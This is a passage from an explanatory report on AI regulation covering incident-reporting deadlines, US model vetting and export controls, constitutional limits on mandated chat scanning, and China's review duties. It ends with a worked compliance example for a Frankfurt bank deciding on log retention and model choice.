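The other reporting laws concern serious failures of the model or the developer. In the EU, Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The EU's code of practice for such models, published in July 2025, adds deadlines for the companies that sign it, ranging from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health or property.

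California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a qualifying incident, while New York's RAISE Act will give them 72 hours, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. If a developer discovers such an incident at noon on Monday, 4 January 2027, it must report it to New York by noon on Thursday and to California by 19 January. A developer covered by both laws will in practice follow New York's deadline.

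Both states also require large developers to send regulators summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, normally every three months. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) adds that New York will accept an incident report made under federal rules if the state's regulator has designated those rules as substantially equivalent or stricter.

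These reports reveal little about customers. IRMI lists what New York's reporting form will require: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description and whether the incident involved internal use. It doesn't list transcripts. The reports also reveal little about ordinary misuse, because the laws concentrate on catastrophic risks. If a thief used a bank's stolen key to rob a French retail chain, probably neither law would require a report.

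### Vetting models and restricting users

President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that lets developers submit their most advanced models to the government before release. PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) reports that the review looks for national security risks. Under the order, a developer can ask officials whether its model is a "covered frontier model", a government category separate from Anthropic's covered models. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model, and work with officials to choose those partners.

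The order rules out using this framework as a compulsory licence (Arnold & Porter, *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight*, 2026). According to the Center for American Progress, the administration reportedly finished the framework's details in early August but did not publish them. Customers therefore can't read the terms under which officials may have examined the models they are buying.

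Export controls bind companies whether they agree or not. Ten days after the voluntary order, the government used them to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Digital Policy Alert records that the Commerce Department ended the restriction on 30 June. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the restriction the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

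Such an order can also affect the provider's customers. US rules treat giving a foreign national access to controlled technology inside the United States as a *deemed export*. A company that has built a restricted model into its own software could therefore breach the rules when a foreign employee or contractor uses that software, even without an account with the provider. Greenberg Traurig advises companies to identify every tool that could call the model, including tools that automatically switch to the newest version, and to record when they cut off access.

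### When the state orders a search

US law on abuse images doesn't require companies to search for them, in large part because of the Fourth Amendment, which protects people from unreasonable searches by the government. The amendment doesn't restrict a private company that reads its users' text on its own initiative and passes on what it finds. But if the government orders the reading, or encourages it strongly enough, a court may treat the company as the government's agent. The search could then require a warrant, and prosecutors might be unable to use evidence found without one, which could make some offenders harder to convict.

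Appeals courts have upheld the law requiring companies to report abuse images because it does not require them to search for such images, as de Mello Barreto explains. In *United States v. Rosenow*, the Ninth Circuit reasoned that "mandated reporting is different than mandated searching".

Congress could instead require companies to keep records. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 makes banks record their customers' identities and transactions, and report transactions above certain thresholds. The Supreme Court upheld it in 1974. The government still needed legal process to obtain the records, the law covered specific kinds of transaction, and the records had a clear connection to law enforcement. A similar law for AI might make providers keep requests that match a published list of signs of bioweapons work.

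Chats may deserve more protection than bank records. Under an older doctrine, people lose their reasonable expectation of privacy in information they give to a company. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to extend that doctrine to records of where a phone had been. Lower courts have since considered how revealing the data is, how much it covers, and whether its collection is automatic and hard to avoid.

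Conversations with a chatbot score highly on the first factor and increasingly on the second. In March 2025, de Mello Barreto thought the third was the weakest argument for protection, because people type their questions deliberately. This reasoning applies less to agents, whose logs fill with files that nobody chose to send.

De Mello Barreto suggests several safeguards that might help a monitoring law survive a constitutional challenge. Software would scan only for signs of catastrophic misuse that the law had defined in advance. Companies could not hand over unflagged conversations in bulk, they would delete data after a set time, and people could sue over improper access. The scanning resembles that in Anthropic's customer-hosted system, but Anthropic chose to scan its customers' logs, and the same scan would raise Fourth Amendment problems if Congress required it.

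### China's duty to review

China requires many of the measures that would be constitutionally doubtful in the United States. Its provisions on *deep synthesis*, in force since January 2023, cover services that generate text, images, audio or video. Providers must verify users' real identities, for example through a phone or identity-card number. They must also review what users enter and what the system produces, either with software or by hand, and report illegal content to the authorities.

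Under the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, which took effect that August, a provider that discovers someone using its service for illegal activity must warn, restrict or cut off that person, keep the records and report the matter. The Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to keep network logs for at least six months.

Chinese law protects confidentiality too. The Interim Measures forbid providers from collecting unnecessary personal information or unlawfully keeping prompts that identify a user. These limits protect users from the company more than from the state. A provider in China has less doubt than an American one about whether to inspect users' conversations and whom to report them to, and its users have less reason to speak freely. The Interim Measures do not cover organisations that use generative AI without offering it to the public, so they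 would not apply to a bank's internal tool.

### A Frankfurt bank and Fable 5.2

Suppose a bank in Frankfurt wants to use Fable 5.2, one of Anthropic's covered models, for two jobs. The loans department will build it into a tool that scores applicants, and the security team will use it to repair payment software. The bank's lawyers could take the duties in this order:

1. **Assign the roles.** Anthropic provides the model and a cloud company hosts the storage. The bank deploys both tools and is probably also the provider of the loan tool. It is the controller of its customers' data.
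2. **Check who may use the model.** No US order restricts Fable 5.2 in early December 2026. But nearly everyone at the bank is a foreign national in US terms, so another order like June's would cut off the whole bank. It should approve a substitute in advance, from a different developer if possible.
3. **Justify the 30-day log.** The bank has to record why the log is necessary and what protects the people named in it. Reports of month-long attacks on stolen keys support the purpose, though not the exact period.
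4. **Plan the six-month log.** If the tool scores 400 applicants a day, six months of event records come to about 73,000 entries. Keeping the full text of 20,000 daily prompts for as long would mean storing more than 3.6 million. The AI Act makes banks keep these logs with the documentation that financial services law already requires.
5. **Prepare for deletion requests.** An applicant can ask the bank to erase personal data. The GDPR lets the bank refuse where another law makes it keep the record, but not merely because the text might be useful one day.
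6. **Prepare for incidents.** Under Article 26, a deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. EU rules on banks' digital resilience separately require a first notice of a major IT incident within 24 hours of the bank becoming aware of it. An alert from Anthropic about a stolen key could start that clock, so the bank can't wait the seven days that Anthropic allows for a reply.

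Most of the apparent conflicts between these duties disappear on inspection.

| Demands that seem to clash | Do they? |
|---|---|
| The AI Act's six months and the GDPR's limit on storage | Hardly. A legal duty is a reason to keep data, and Article 26 gives way where data protection law provides otherwise |
| Anthropic's 30 days and the GDPR's limit on storage | Possibly. The 30 days are a contract term, so the bank can choose another model if it can't justify them |
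| Reporting abuse images and ZDR | No. The provider can keep the one image and nothing else |
| Incident reports and customers' confidentiality | Rarely. A short description of the event is usually enough |
| A US preservation order and the GDPR's duty to delete | Yes. The 2025 order expressly overrode privacy laws |
| A US nationality rule and the GDPR's limit on collection | Yes, if another order comes. Somebody would have to collect nationalities in order to apply it |

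datenschutz notizen's *AI Logging under the EU AI Act* treats the six-month minimum as a baseline for a company's deletion schedule. That is sensible for the event log, but the bank should not stretch it to cover every prompt. The two kinds of record need separate storage and separate deletion dates.

For the security team, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards probably meets the most duties. The bank can keep the text in its own European storage under its own key, delete it after 30 days and still have the scans Anthropic wants. If an American court ordered Anthropic to preserve everything, Anthropic would have little text to preserve. The cloud company might also receive an order, since US law can reach data American companies hold abroad, but without the bank's key it could hand over only encrypted records. The bank's contract would still have to address flagged text.

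The loan tool may not need Fable. Claude Opus 5.5 is not a covered model, so the bank could run the tool on it with ZDR and keep the event log itself. Applicants' details would then stay out of any safety log, and the bank would have less to justify to a regulator.

A European institution already uses a stricter version of this arrangement. EDPS (2026), a notice from the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, describes how the regulator's staff use a chat service run by the European Commission, with some models hosted on Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds. The Commission has had the cloud provider's abuse monitoring switched off and checks every prompt and answer with its own scanner. The cloud companies don't store the prompts or answers. The Commission keeps audit logs for a year, including encrypted prompts and answers that even its administrators cannot read.

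So even a privacy regulator accepts a log twelve times as long as Anthropic's, provided the model's supplier doesn't hold it. But the supplier then sees nothing, so it can't link attacks that span several institutions. The bank couldn't copy this arrangement for Fable 5.2 anyway, because Anthropic insists on its own monitoring.

A hospital would face the same steps with less room for error, because its prompts contain health data and its doctors owe patients secrecy. To process health data, it needs a specific exception under the GDPR as well as a general legal ground. It would do best to keep names out of prompts wherever the task allows, and to use a covered model only for work that a model with ZDR can't do. If its tool counts as a medical device, the logging duty starts in August 2028 instead of December 2027.
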